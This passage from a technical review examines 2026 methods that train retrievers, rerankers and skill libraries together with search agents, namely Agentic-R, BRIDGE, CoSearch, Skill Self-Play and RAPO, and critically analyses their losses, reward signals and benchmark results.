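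1. The agent, which starts as Qwen2.5-7B, trains for 500 steps against the current retriever, which starts as E5. It answers questions from two human-written datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and earns a reward when its answer exactly matches the reference.
2. The trained agent works through the training questions again. For each query it writes, the retriever returns 20 candidate passages.
3. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the 20 passages and scores each from 0 to 100 for relevance to the query. Where possible, it also sees an intermediate answer (here, Thomas Bouch), which the same model has inferred from the agent's full attempt and the human reference answer.
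4. The agent goes back to the point of the query, receives a single candidate passage and carries on to a final answer. The passage gets 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The agent does this for every candidate.
5. The system ranks the passages by correctness first and relevance second. The top passage becomes the positive example if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60 for relevance. Otherwise the system discards the query. Fifteen lower-ranked passages become negative examples.
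6. The retriever trains on these examples, and the next iteration begins with the agent.

Suppose the agent searches for "designer of Tay railway bridge" and the large model can't infer the intermediate answer, which tends to happen when the agent's own attempt failed. With invented scores, three of the candidates might rank like this:

| Passage | Agent's final answer | Correct | Relevance | Rank |
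|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the first bridge, naming Bouch | Thursby | 1 | 85 | 1 |
| Report of the storm in 1879 | Thursby | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| History of the replacement bridge, naming William Barlow | Barlow's birthplace | 0 | 90 | 3 |

The Barlow passage would rank first if only relevance counted. If the ranking used only correctness, the Bouch passage and the storm report would tie, even though the storm report names no designer and the agent presumably had to search again or rely on memory to answer "Thursby". If the retriever hadn't found the Bouch passage, the storm report would rank first but fail the relevance threshold, and the system would drop the query.

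### Contrastive training

The retriever learns from these examples by contrastive training, which moves the embedding of a query closer to its positive passage and further from the negative ones. The loss for one query is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,z^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{z} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,z)/\tau}}$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the query, $z^+$ that of the positive passage, and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity count heavily. If the Bouch passage has a similarity of 0.80, the Barlow passage 0.82 and the storm report 0.70, the fraction for the Bouch passage is 12% and the loss is 2.13. If training moves the first two to 0.83 and 0.80, the fraction is 95% and the loss only 0.05.

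Passages chosen for other queries in the same batch also serve as negatives. With 16 passages per query, 32 queries per processor and eight processors, each query has 4,095 negatives. Most have nothing to do with the Tay, so they are easy to reject. The retriever learns to tell one bridge from the other mainly from the 15 negatives among the query's own candidates.

The retriever takes both the original question and the current query as input. The problem in the example can't be solved without the question, because the query mentions "Tay railway bridge" but the detail that the agent needs the first one is only in the question.

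### What the trained retriever added

Liu and colleagues tested the retriever on the same seven benchmarks as Search-R1, with the agent that had trained alongside it and with two agents that hadn't. The scores are average percentages of exact matches:

| Agent | E5 | REPLUG | Agentic-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside Agentic-R | 41.7 | 41.8 | 45.0 |
| R1-Searcher | 41.7 | 40.8 | 43.6 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.2 | 37.7 | 39.4 |

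The REPLUG column gives results for a retriever retrained with REPLUG's method on the same two datasets. It did no better than E5 on average, so training a retriever on a language model's feedback doesn't necessarily help an agent. This may be because REPLUG learns from questions people wrote, while an agent searches with its own shorter queries.

With its own agent, Agentic-R scored 4.0 points higher than E5 on multi-hop benchmarks and 2.3 points higher on single-hop ones. The agent also needed about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA than it did with REPLUG. In one example, the question was who founded the honky-tonk bar at the centre of John Travolta's third major role. The agent sent E5 and Agentic-R the same first query. E5 returned a general biography of Travolta, and the agent guessed the wrong film from it and never corrected the mistake. Agentic-R returned a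 passage about *Urban Cowboy* that describes the film as his third major role and names the bar, Gilley's.

The method also worked with other starting retrievers. One iteration improved BGE, another off-the-shelf retriever, by 2.8 points and a larger version of E5 by 1.9.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the scheme after one iteration to find out which labels mattered. The full version averaged 42.3, compared with 39.6 for untrained E5. The average was 41.1 without the correctness test, which is based on the agent's own success or failure, and 40.6 without the large model's relevance scores, so the relevance scores contributed more. Removing the original question from the retriever's input gave 41.6.

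Adding the agent's earlier queries to that input lowered performance by 0.7 points with Liu and colleagues' own agent and by 2.8 with R1-Searcher. The first drop comes entirely from the small Bamboogle benchmark, but the second is spread over several benchmarks. The retriever in *ITER* (2026), which reads the agent's reasoning and earlier queries, beat an earlier retriever trained on agent searches by 6.9% on one benchmark and 15.4% on another, though it also used different training labels. So the history may be useful to a retriever that has learned to use it.

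### Two useful iterations

Crossing the agents with the retrievers gives a clearer picture of where the gains came from:

| | E5 | Retriever after one update | Retriever after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 39.6 | 42.3 | not reported |
| Second agent | 41.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 |

The first retriever update added 2.6 points. Retraining the agent with the updated retriever added 1.9 more. The second retriever update added another 0.9, but a third iteration made the results slightly worse.

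The second agent is also 2.1 points better than the first when both search with the original E5, so its whole improvement remained without the trained retriever. Perhaps the agent learned better habits from practising with better search results, as Liu and colleagues believe. But if the second agent continued from the first, it may have benefited from more training. Training a second agent with E5 would have distinguished between these explanations, and this comparison matters most for the argument that a fixed retriever limits a loop.

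The benefit of the second retriever update is also uncertain. Excluding Bamboogle reduces it from 0.9 to 0.5 points, and from 1.2 to 0.3 points with R1-Searcher.

Training the retriever evidently didn't prevent a plateau. But the agent trained on the same human questions in every iteration, so it could never encounter new kinds of task. The result suggests that an agent and a retriever soon finish adapting to each other on a fixed set of questions. It doesn't show how a trained retriever would affect a proposer that uses it to find new material.

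### BRIDGE trains only the query side

Agentic-R updates its retriever in separate stages, with hundreds of steps of agent training in between. BRIDGE, which Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, updates the retriever while the agent is learning. They argue that reinforcement learning penalizes the wrong component in ordinary search agents. If the retriever returns a useless passage and the attempt fails, the update makes the agent's query and reasoning less probable, even when both were sensible, and leaves the retriever unchanged.

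Updating a retriever frequently can be expensive, because a change to the part that encodes passages puts every stored embedding out of date. REALM's developers rebuilt the whole index every several hundred steps. Izacard and colleagues estimated that rebuilding an index of 37 million passages every 1,000 steps would add about 30% to the cost of training. BRIDGE avoids the cost by scoring a passage $d$ as

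$$s(h, d) = f_\eta(h)^\top g(d)$$

where $h$ is the agent's search history up to the current query. Only the query encoder $f_\eta$ learns, through a small set of added parameters. The passage encoder $g$ is frozen, so each passage keeps its embedding for the whole run. REALM did the same in its final training stage. The drawback is that two passages with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical scores whatever the query, a restriction that doesn't apply to a trained reranker like the one in CoSearch.

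### Its two training signals

The first signal is the probability that the agent's language model gives to the human reference answer $y$ after reading a passage. The retriever minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAG}} = -\log \sum_d \rho_\eta(d \mid h)\, p_\theta(y \mid h, d)$$

where $\rho_\eta(d \mid h)$ is the retriever's probability for passage $d$ among the top candidates and $p_\theta$ is the language model's probability for the answer. This is essentially REALM's objective, applied to each search an agent makes.

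Suppose the agent has found Bouch and now searches for his birthplace. The retriever assigns each of three passages a probability of one third. The model gives "Thursby" a probability of 0.30 when it reads a biography of Bouch, 0.04 when it reads a history of the bridge, and 0.02 when it reads a passage about someone else called Bouch. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.36, gives shares of 83%, 11% and 6%. Training moves the retriever's probabilities towards these shares.

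This works less well for the earlier search for the designer. A passage that names Bouch may be what the agent needs, but it doesn't mention Thursby, so reading it may barely raise the probability of the final answer. The second signal is supposed to help here, because it depends on how the whole attempt ended. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a GRPO advantage based on whether its answer was right. BRIDGE divides that advantage among the passages, using the same shares as above. The retriever raises the passages' scores after an above-average attempt and lowers them after a below-average one.

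Oddly, in a failed attempt, this rule lowers the score most for the passage that best supports the right answer. Xiao and colleagues show an attempt in which the agent had to name the father of the singer Matthieu Chedid. It retrieved passages saying he was the son of Louis Chedid but answered "Jacques Dutronc". If other attempts at that question had succeeded, this one would have had a negative advantage, and the rule would have lowered the scores of the passages that contained the answer. Successful attempts that used the same passages would offset this, and so would the first signal.

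The loss weights the attempt's outcome at 80% and the answer's probability at 20%. But the outcome often contributes nothing, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail produces no advantage. At step 100, the advantage was zero for 85% of the searches that Xiao and colleagues examined. The answer's probability still distinguished between passages in those cases. The retriever's own top candidate out of ten had an average probability of 0.11, little better than chance, but after weighting by the answer's probability, the top candidate had 88% of the total.

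### Nested optimisation

Xiao and colleagues found that the order of training matters. They started from VT-Search, a search agent with a fixed retriever. Tuning the retriever first and then training the agent brought larger gains than doing it the other way round, which on some single-hop benchmarks left the agent worse than before. They therefore treat the retriever as an inner problem and the agent as an outer one:

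$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}\big(\theta, \eta^*(\theta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \eta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\eta \mathcal{L}_{\text{RAG}}(\theta, \eta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's parameters, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the agent's expected reward rises. Each agent has a retriever that suits it best, and the aim is to find the agent that does best when paired with that retriever.

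Solving this exactly would require retraining the retriever to completion after every small change to the agent. BRIDGE instead collects a batch of attempts, periodically updates the retriever by one step using both signals, and then updates the agent by one step using the reward alone. A closer approximation would keep two copies of the retriever. BRIDGE keeps only one, which halves the peak memory for each retriever update.

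The shortcut is accurate if small changes to the retriever's parameters barely affect the agent's reward. Xiao and colleagues plotted the reward as the parameters moved in random directions and found it fairly flat. This is in some tension with their finding that training the retriever raises scores a great deal, although random directions could easily miss the few that change the reward.

### BRIDGE's results

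Xiao and colleagues trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 250 steps and allowed two searches per attempt. These are percentages of exact matches:

| Model | System | Retriever | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Search-R1 | fixed | 45.1 | 24.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | VT-Search | fixed | 51.7 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Agentic-R | trained | 48.5 | 19.5 | 31.9 |
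| Qwen2.5-3B | BRIDGE | trained | 50.9 | 34.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | fixed | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VT-Search | fixed | 55.2 | 39.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agentic-R | trained | 51.8 | 39.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BRIDGE | trained | 54.9 | 43.2 | 48.2 |

BRIDGE's whole advantage over VT-Search comes from multi-hop questions. On single-hop questions it is slightly behind at both sizes.

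The 7B scores for Agentic-R come from its original paper. Agentic-R was trained on TriviaQA and BRIDGE on Natural Questions, and each does better on the benchmark it was trained on. On the other five benchmarks, which neither trained on, BRIDGE leads by 3.5 points. The two systems also differ in their reinforcement learning method and in the number of searches they allow, so the lead can't be attributed to how they train the retriever. For the 3B comparison, Xiao and colleagues ran Agentic-R themselves, and it took 43.8 hours, compared with 22.5 for BRIDGE.

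Extra computation accounts for little of BRIDGE's gain over VT-Search. With a 3B model, BRIDGE took about twice as long to train as VT-Search. Giving VT-Search 16 attempts per question instead of eight made the total training times similar, but raised its multi-hop average only from 21.7 to 23.3, compared with 31.3 for BRIDGE.

A set of runs with the 3B base model varied how the retriever learns:

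| Retriever training | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (VT-Search) | 21.7 | 34.7 |
| Answer probability, before the agent trains | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Attempt outcome, during agent training | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| Answer probability, during agent training | 23.0 | 35.5 |
| Both signals, during agent training (BRIDGE) | 31.3 | 40.3 |

During agent training, each signal alone added less than a point to the overall average, while the two together added 5.6. Xiao and colleagues credit the nested design for the larger gain. But the run with only answer probability already adapts the retriever to the agent while the agent learns from its reward, and the other signal was zero for 85% of the searches examined. It is surprising that adding this signal raised the average by nearly five more points, and the result needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

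It is also unclear how much of BRIDGE's gain comes from better retrieval. In several printed examples, the BRIDGE agent follows a failed first search with a more precise query. Asked for the genre of *Hang-On*, it first got passages about bands, then searched for "Hang On (video game)" and answered correctly, while VT-Search answered "punk". The agent searched better in these cases, but the trained retriever may or may not have caused this. Testing BRIDGE's final agent with the original E5, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs, would help to settle the question. When Xiao and colleagues replaced E5 with a far larger retriever and trained with BRIDGE again, the 7B average was 48.1 instead of 48.2, so by that stage the retriever's size was not limiting performance.

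The same training carried over modestly to medicine. Trained on general questions and tested with a collection that included medical papers and textbooks, BRIDGE averaged 70.7% on five medical benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for VT-Search.

### Documents that no retriever can find

Both systems search the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and better ranking can't retrieve a passage that isn't in it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared this copy with the evidence annotators had marked for HotpotQA and two other multi-hop datasets. The copy lacked 295,331 of the marked documents. Of 9,000 questions they sampled for training, 3,321 relied on at least one missing document.

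A Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once during training, presumably from memory or by a lucky guess. The reward then reinforces whatever searches came before the answer. Such answers could also mislead Agentic-R's correctness test, since an agent that already knows the answer will reach it after reading almost any passage. The relevance threshold guards against this, which may be one reason the large model's scores mattered so much.

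When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the collection used in training, scores on the same test rose by 2 to 6 points, depending on the reinforcement learning method. When they instead removed the unanswerable questions, scores with the two collections differed by at most about a point. The harm therefore came mostly from training on questions whose evidence was missing. Repairing the corpus seems to have raised scores about as much as training the retriever did in the Agentic-R experiment, though the models and benchmarks differ.

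### Which parts of the signal are self-generated

Neither system has a proposer, so neither is a self-generated task loop. They differ in how much of the retriever's training signal comes from the agent:

| Part of the signal | Agentic-R | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human datasets | Human datasets |
| Reference answers | Human datasets | Human datasets |
| Search queries and attempts | The agent | The agent |
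| Candidate passages | The current retriever | The current retriever |
| Relevance of each passage | A 72B model, guided by the human answer | The agent's own probability for the human answer |
| Success of each attempt | Exact match with the human answer | Exact match with the human answer |

BRIDGE needs no larger model, so it is closer to what the position paper calls for. But both of its signals use the human answer. If a proposer supplied a wrong answer instead, both signals would favour passages that support the error, and nothing in BRIDGE would reveal it. In Agentic-R, the 72B model at least reads the passages separately, though it may also have been given an intermediate answer derived from the wrong one.

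Other methods take labels from the agent's behaviour. In *Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026), a critic model reads the agent's reasoning after each search and judges whether the evidence was sufficient. If it wasn't, the system rewrites the query, and both successful and failed rewrites become training examples for the retriever. *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (2026) treats the document where an agent stopped searching as probably relevant and uses the documents it passed through as contrasting examples. If an agent stopped at the replacement bridge's history because it concluded that Barlow was the designer, the retriever would learn to rank that passage first.

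## CoSearch: training the reranker together with the agent

Agentic-R and *BRIDGE* (2026) adapt the retriever to the agent. CoSearch, which appeared in April 2026, leaves the retriever fixed and trains a reranker instead. The retriever, again E5, searches the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns 50 passages for each query. The reranker chooses the five that the agent reads. The agent and the reranker learn at the same time, from the same attempts. Song, Long and Chang had already trained a reranker and an answering model on one shared reward in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026), but their system searches only once per question.

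CoSearch scores answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "Thomas Bouch" and the agent answers "Bouch", its F1 is 0.67, because its one word is correct but covers only half of the reference. Exact match would score the same answer 0. The scores below therefore can't be compared with those for Agentic-R and BRIDGE.

### The oracle test

CoSearch first measured how much a fixed ranking limits an agent. After each search, it moved any of the 50 retrieved passages that contained the reference answer to the top, then gave the agent the first five. If no passage contained the answer, the order stayed the same. The agent carried on from what it had read, so a better result early on could change its later queries. The paper calls this an oracle because it uses an answer that a real system wouldn't have.

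The oracle raised average F1 on the usual seven benchmarks from 0.546 to 0.626 (+14.7%) for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 0.440 to 0.558 (+26.8%) for a 3-billion-parameter agent. Evidently the retriever often finds a passage with the answer but ranks it too low to reach the agent. This hurts the smaller agent more, perhaps because it is worse at recovering with another search.

CoSearch treats the oracle as an upper bound on ranking, but the bound is rough. Suppose the agent asks where Thomas Bouch was born and the top five passages all mention Thursby. The selection itself is then a hint, which a reranker that doesn't know the answer can't give. But the oracle doesn't help with the earlier search for the bridge's designer, because a passage naming Bouch needn't mention Thursby. The oracle leaves such a passage where the retriever put it, while a good reranker would move it up.

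The oracle only reorders the 50 passages that E5 has found, so its results are not an upper limit on what a better retriever could do. If Bouch's biography ranks 51st or is missing from the corpus, the oracle can't supply it. Zhao and colleagues found that missing documents are common in this copy of Wikipedia. A trained retriever or a fuller corpus might therefore add more than the oracle did.

### What the reranker does

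The reranker is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It reads the original question, the agent's current query and all 50 passages, writes a short analysis, and lists the best five in order. Unlike an ordinary reranker, it can compare the passages with one another. This takes a lot of compute, since 50 passages of about 100 words each add up to about 5,000 words per search. The 3-billion-parameter agent used the same reranker, which is more than twice the agent's size.

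The reranker's reward combines two scores. The relevance score checks whether a passage containing the reference answer appears in the top one, the top three and the top five. The outcome score depends on the agent's final answer. How they combine depends on whether the answer was among the 50 passages to begin with. In these invented examples, the agent is looking for the birthplace of the Tay bridge's designer and ends up answering "Thursby" each time:

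| Query | Passage mentioning Thursby | Relevance | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Bouch birthplace | Ranked first | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thomas Bouch birthplace | Among the 50 but left out of the five | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| designer of Tay railway bridge | Not among the 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent must have relied on memory or on another search. The reranker gets no credit for this, because the outcome counts only when the relevance score reaches 0.5. (If the three checks have equal weight, a passage in third place scores 0.67 and qualifies, while one in fourth place scores 0.33 and doesn't.)

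In the third row, no ranking could have put the answer near the top, so the reranker's reward depends entirely on whether the agent eventually answers correctly. The reranker can therefore learn to favour a passage that names Bouch. But this reward is only loosely tied to the quality of the ranking. In one of the developers' examples, the agent had to say whether two films came from the same country, and the reference answer was "yes". None of the 50 passages about the second film contained that word. The reranker returned the retriever's first five passages in their original order and earned a reward of 1 because the agent eventually answered correctly.

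Lucky guesses on questions with missing evidence make this worse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the agent answered 866 such questions, nearly a tenth of the training set, correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. About 60% of CoSearch's training questions come from the same three multi-hop datasets, so its reranker could also receive rewards for lucky guesses.

### Comparing rankings of different queries

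GRPO scores each output against other outputs for the same input, but the reranker rarely gets the same input twice, because the agent words its queries differently in each attempt at a question and gets back different passages. Sampling several rankings for each query would provide outputs to compare, but the agent would have to finish the question from each one. With two searches per attempt, eight attempts contain 16 rankings, and trying eight versions of each would take 128 completed attempts instead of eight.

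CoSearch avoids the extra attempts by treating similar queries as if they were the same input:

1. It collects all the searches from the eight attempts at one question.
2. It separates the searches whose 50 passages contain the answer from those whose passages don't.
3. Within each set, it groups queries whose wording overlaps by an F1 of at least 0.8.
4. It discards groups of fewer than three and calculates GRPO advantages within the rest.

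For example, "designer of Tay railway bridge" and "designer of first Tay railway bridge" have an F1 of 0.91, so they go in the same group. If three rankings in a group have rewards of 2, 2 and 0, their advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41.

The second step matters because the two kinds of search have different maximum rewards. When the answer isn't among the passages, even the best ranking can earn only 1. If that ranking were grouped with others that earned 2, it would get a negative advantage, and training would penalize the reranker for the retriever's failure.

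CoSearch calls this semantic grouping, but the method only compares the words in the queries. "Who designed the Tay railway bridge" scores well below 0.8 against the first query above, although the two mean the same thing. Conversely, one group printed in the paper contains queries about who operates Northern Cyprus's embassy in Istanbul, in Kemerhisar and in Samsun. These queries share six of their seven words but need different evidence.

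GiGPO, an earlier method, trains the agent itself by grouping similar steps from different attempts. When Zhao and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, the simplest method, which gives every step credit for the final answer, came first in three of five settings. An agent can do without groups of similar steps because GRPO can compare its whole attempts, but the reranker has no equally natural comparison.

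### How much of the gap CoSearch closed

The developers compared CoSearch with the same kind of agent using no reranker and using a fixed one. The fixed reranker had trained in advance, with the same relevance score, on 92,160 queries from Natural Questions and a set of web searches. These are the 7-billion-parameter agent's average F1 scores with different numbers of passages:

| Passages the agent reads | No reranker | Fixed reranker | CoSearch | Oracle |
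|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.612 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.631 |
| 5 (standard) | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.568 | 0.626 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.639 |

In the standard setting, CoSearch closed 27% of the gap between no reranker and the oracle. About a third of that improvement came from the fixed reranker, so joint training closed roughly 19% of the gap. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, the averages were 0.440 with no reranker, 0.460 with the fixed one and 0.471 with CoSearch. CoSearch closed a similar share of the gap here, 26%, but joint training accounted for only 9 percentage points of that.

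Even these figures may overstate the benefit of joint training. CoSearch's reranker was trained on four question-answering datasets, three of them multi-hop, while the fixed reranker was trained on no multi-hop questions. Some of the difference could therefore come from CoSearch's more suitable training questions. A fairer control would be to train a reranker on the agent's queries from those datasets, freeze it, and then train a new agent to use it.

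Reranking helps most when the agent reads few passages. CoSearch's lead over no reranker is 0.040 with one passage and 0.016 with ten. Giving the agent ten unranked passages worked only slightly better than letting the fixed reranker choose five. The oracle's score dips from three passages to five, which suggests that differences of about half a point can arise by chance.

The 3-billion-parameter agent's results show where ranking helped:

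| Benchmarks | No reranker | Fixed reranker | CoSearch | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 0.531 | 0.565 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Multi-hop | 0.371 | 0.382 | 0.389 | 0.499 |

CoSearch closed nearly half of the gap to the oracle on single-hop questions but only 14% on multi-hop ones. On MuSiQue it scored 0.193, compared with 0.189 for no reranker and 0.308 for the oracle. Multi-hop questions need several documents, so more of the searches can't return the answer, and on those searches the reranker can learn only from the outcome. The agent may also fail at a step that better ranking can't fix.

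CoSearch's agent also searched less, averaging 1.67 searches per question, almost the same as with the oracle, compared with 2.05 with no reranker. The developers conclude that better passages make further searching unnecessary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with the fixed reranker scored higher than the one with no reranker but searched more, at 2.62 times per question. An agent's search habits may also depend on what happened to earn rewards early in training.

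### Removing parts of the design

The developers also changed one part of CoSearch at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter agent. Their printed averages aren't all calculated the same way. Some give each of the seven benchmarks equal weight, and others give equal weight to the single-hop and multi-hop groups. The last column uses the first method throughout:

| Version | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Average as printed | Average recalculated |
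|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoSearch | 0.619 | 0.529 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| One model as both agent and reranker | 0.613 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| No outcome score | 0.612 | 0.508 | 0.560 | 0.553 |
| No relevance score | 0.591 | 0.513 | 0.552 | 0.546 |
| Reranker that scores passages separately | 0.601 | 0.501 | 0.551 | 0.544 |
| No grouping by wording | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.549 | 0.542 |

By the recalculated averages, the last three versions did no better than an agent with no reranker, which scored 0.546, so training a reranker alongside an agent is easy to get wrong. With the relevance score alone, joint training only matched the fixed reranker. The outcome score seems to have made adapting to the agent worthwhile, and most of its benefit came on multi-hop questions.

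A 3-billion-parameter reranker couldn't reliably produce a valid list from 50 passages, and training broke down. This matters for a model that trains on its own tasks, because it would ideally supply its own reranker. A single 7-billion-parameter model did work as both agent and reranker, though less well, which CoSearch attributes to conflicts between what the two roles have to learn.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) reports similar results for a different pair of roles. One role searches, and the other either answers from the passages it receives or declines to answer. The searcher earns a reward when the passages contain the reference answer and the answerer doesn't decline. Rewarding the searcher for a correct final answer instead lowered the average by 1.6 points, and rewarding it only for passages that contain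 the answer lowered the average by 2.2. More than half of the second drop comes from Bamboogle, so it's uncertain which change does more harm. When the researchers trained small sets of added parameters, sharing one set between the roles worked slightly better at first, but separate sets later did better.

Their system and CoSearch both identify useful passages by searching for the text of the answer. Park and colleagues point out that this misses evidence that is worded differently and accepts accidental matches. If the answer is Thursby, Bouch's birthplace, a passage saying he was "a native of a village near Carlisle" wouldn't count, but one that mentioned Thursby in a list of railway stations would.

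### Beyond the 50 passages

How much a reranker can add depends on the retriever that supplies its documents. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) tests one reranker with two retrievers. Replacing a keyword retriever with E5 improved the initial ranking by 20 and 23 points out of 100 on two standard tests. The reranker then improved on E5's ranking by only about one point. CoSearch gained more than this with the same family of retriever, but it still can't rank documents that E5 fails to retrieve.

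An agent can also learn to get more out of frozen search components. In *Learning to Program Retrievals*, the agent writes short programs that can combine keyword search, E5 and an off-the-shelf reranker. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the same seven benchmarks, the average share of exact matches was 48.5% with E5 alone, 49.1% with keyword search added, and 52.2% when the agent could also merge and rerank the results. The researchers then took programs that had failed, tried small changes such as fetching more passages, and trained the agent on the versions that found the evidence. This raised the average to 53.1%. Poor results from one fixed search method therefore don't prove that its components need training, since the agent might learn to use them better.

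For a self-generated loop, CoSearch's dependence on known answers is a bigger obstacle than its fixed retriever. CoSearch takes all 51,200 training questions and their reference answers from existing datasets. The relevance score, the outcome score and the grouping all use the reference answer, so if a proposer wrote that answer instead, a single wrong one would corrupt all three. Some relevance labels don't need a reference answer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) trained a retriever by treating passages that its agent chose to keep as relevant and those it discarded as possible negative examples. Labels taken from an agent's behaviour can repeat the agent's mistakes.

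CoSearch also provides little evidence about whether joint training prevents a plateau. Its run lasted 100 steps with 512 questions each, a single pass through the training set, so neither model practised on the same question twice. Park and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps and compared versions from different stages. Later searchers found evidence for harder questions that earlier ones had missed, and later answerers made better use of the same evidence. The searcher and answerer kept adapting to each other with a fixed retriever and no reranker.

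## Memory and skill libraries that grow during training

The position paper proposes that a loop's memory, retriever and reranker should all learn. Memory is the easiest of the three to change, because adding or deleting a note requires no training. Many recent systems store skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task, and most give them to the agent that solves tasks. *SkillRL* (2026) adds skills to a library during reinforcement learning. *Skill1* (2026) trains one model to choose, apply and write skills, using only the outcome of each task. A third system gives its skills to the proposer instead, so it more directly tests whether a growing memory can keep a loop supplied with tasks.

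### What a skill contains

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on tool calling and logic puzzles. In tool calling, the model reads a dialogue and a list of functions, then writes one function call with the right arguments. In the puzzles, it uses clues to work out who lives in which house. The skills tell the proposer how to construct tasks, and the solver never sees them.

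One skill, which the system wrote during training, covers scheduling meetings. It contains:

- a description of the pattern and when to use it
- rules for building the task: the user asks for a meeting within a range of times, and a later message shows that only part of the range is free
- a hint to vary the people, times and topics
- an example, in which Sarah and Alex want to meet between 10:00 and 14:00 but are free only from 10:30 to 11:30
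- a validator, which checks that the call has all its arguments and that the meeting falls within the requested range
- a tally of how often the proposer has used the skill and how the tasks turned out.

A careless solver would copy 10:00 and 14:00 from the request, so the task tests whether it uses the later message.

### How the library changes

Each iteration of tool calling trains the solver on 8,000 tasks. The proposer writes half of them from skills and half without. The system draws skills at random, giving more weight to those whose past tasks passed the structural checks, got matching answers from the proposer and solver, and were suitably difficult. A temporary bonus gives untried skills a higher starting weight than any well-tested skill can have, so they are soon tested.

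(The printed tallies are hard to square with this rule. The scheduling skill has 1,993 uses, and a restaurant-booking skill from the same iteration has 82, but the rule lets one well-tested skill have at most four times the weight of another.)

After each iteration, a frozen copy of the starting model updates the library. It reads tasks that failed the checks and revises the skills the proposer used to write them. The system archives skills whose tasks have become too easy to earn the proposer much reward. To add skills, the frozen model describes the pattern behind tasks of suitable difficulty that the proposer wrote without a skill. The system keeps the description as a new skill if it is complete and not worded too much like an existing one. This adds about 20 skills per iteration, and after five iterations 86 skills had contributed at least one accepted task. Writing and revising skills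 took 6.5% of the running time.

### Freezing or removing the library

Huang and colleagues compared several versions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The scores are average percentages over seven tool-calling tests:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 |
| No library | 64.1 |
| Library frozen at the start | 64.4 |
| Growing library, every skill equally likely | 64.8 |
| Growing library, frozen proposer | 64.6 |
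| Growing library, frozen proposer and frozen difficulty estimates | 63.5 |
| Full system | 66.7 |

The starting library of 15 skills barely improved scores on its own. Letting it grow helped little unless the system also learned which skills to use. A growing library did no better than no library when both the proposer and the difficulty estimates were frozen. Each result is a single score with no spread across training runs, so the 2.3-point gap between a frozen and an evolving library needs to be replicated, and gaps of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret.

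The skills kept tasks closer to the intended difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was about 57% on tasks written from skills and 70% in the version without a library. The version without a library levelled off early, but five iterations are too few to show when the full system would stall.

The library's advantage over self-play without one varied widely among other models. It was 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.8 for Ministral-3-8B. Without the library, the Ministral model could hardly write a valid task, so it had almost nothing to train on. Much of its improvement probably came from learning the output format. For the puzzles, self-play without a library produced no usable training set. With the library, the share of puzzles solved rose by 1.0 to 12.0 points across five models. The freezing tests cover only tool calling.

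The loop needs no answers from outside. A program confirms that each puzzle has exactly one solution. For tool calls, the most common answer among ten solver attempts must match the proposer's reference answer. This check is weaker because the proposer and solver start as the same model and may make the same mistakes, as they did in the Dr. Zero reruns. Huang and colleagues don't report how many tool-calling answers were correct.

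### RAPO: borrowing steps from past attempts

In *RAPO*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) store reasoning steps instead of instructions. They argue that an agent trained only on its own attempts mostly reinforces what it already does, so they insert stored steps into some of its attempts. By default, the steps come from a different, 14-billion-parameter model, and the store stays fixed during training. The experiment therefore tests what a store of past attempts can add, but not the effect of growing that store.

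The other model makes 16 attempts at each training question, and the store keeps the five with the highest reward, split into steps that each contain a thought, a tool call and its result. This gave 169,489 steps for the mathematics and search tasks. The agent then makes 16 attempts at each question, eight of them without the store. In the other eight, each step after the first has a 50% chance of coming from the store, which returns the step whose preceding reasoning is most similar to the agent's reasoning so far. The agent then continues from the retrieved step. The training loss excludes the retrieved text.

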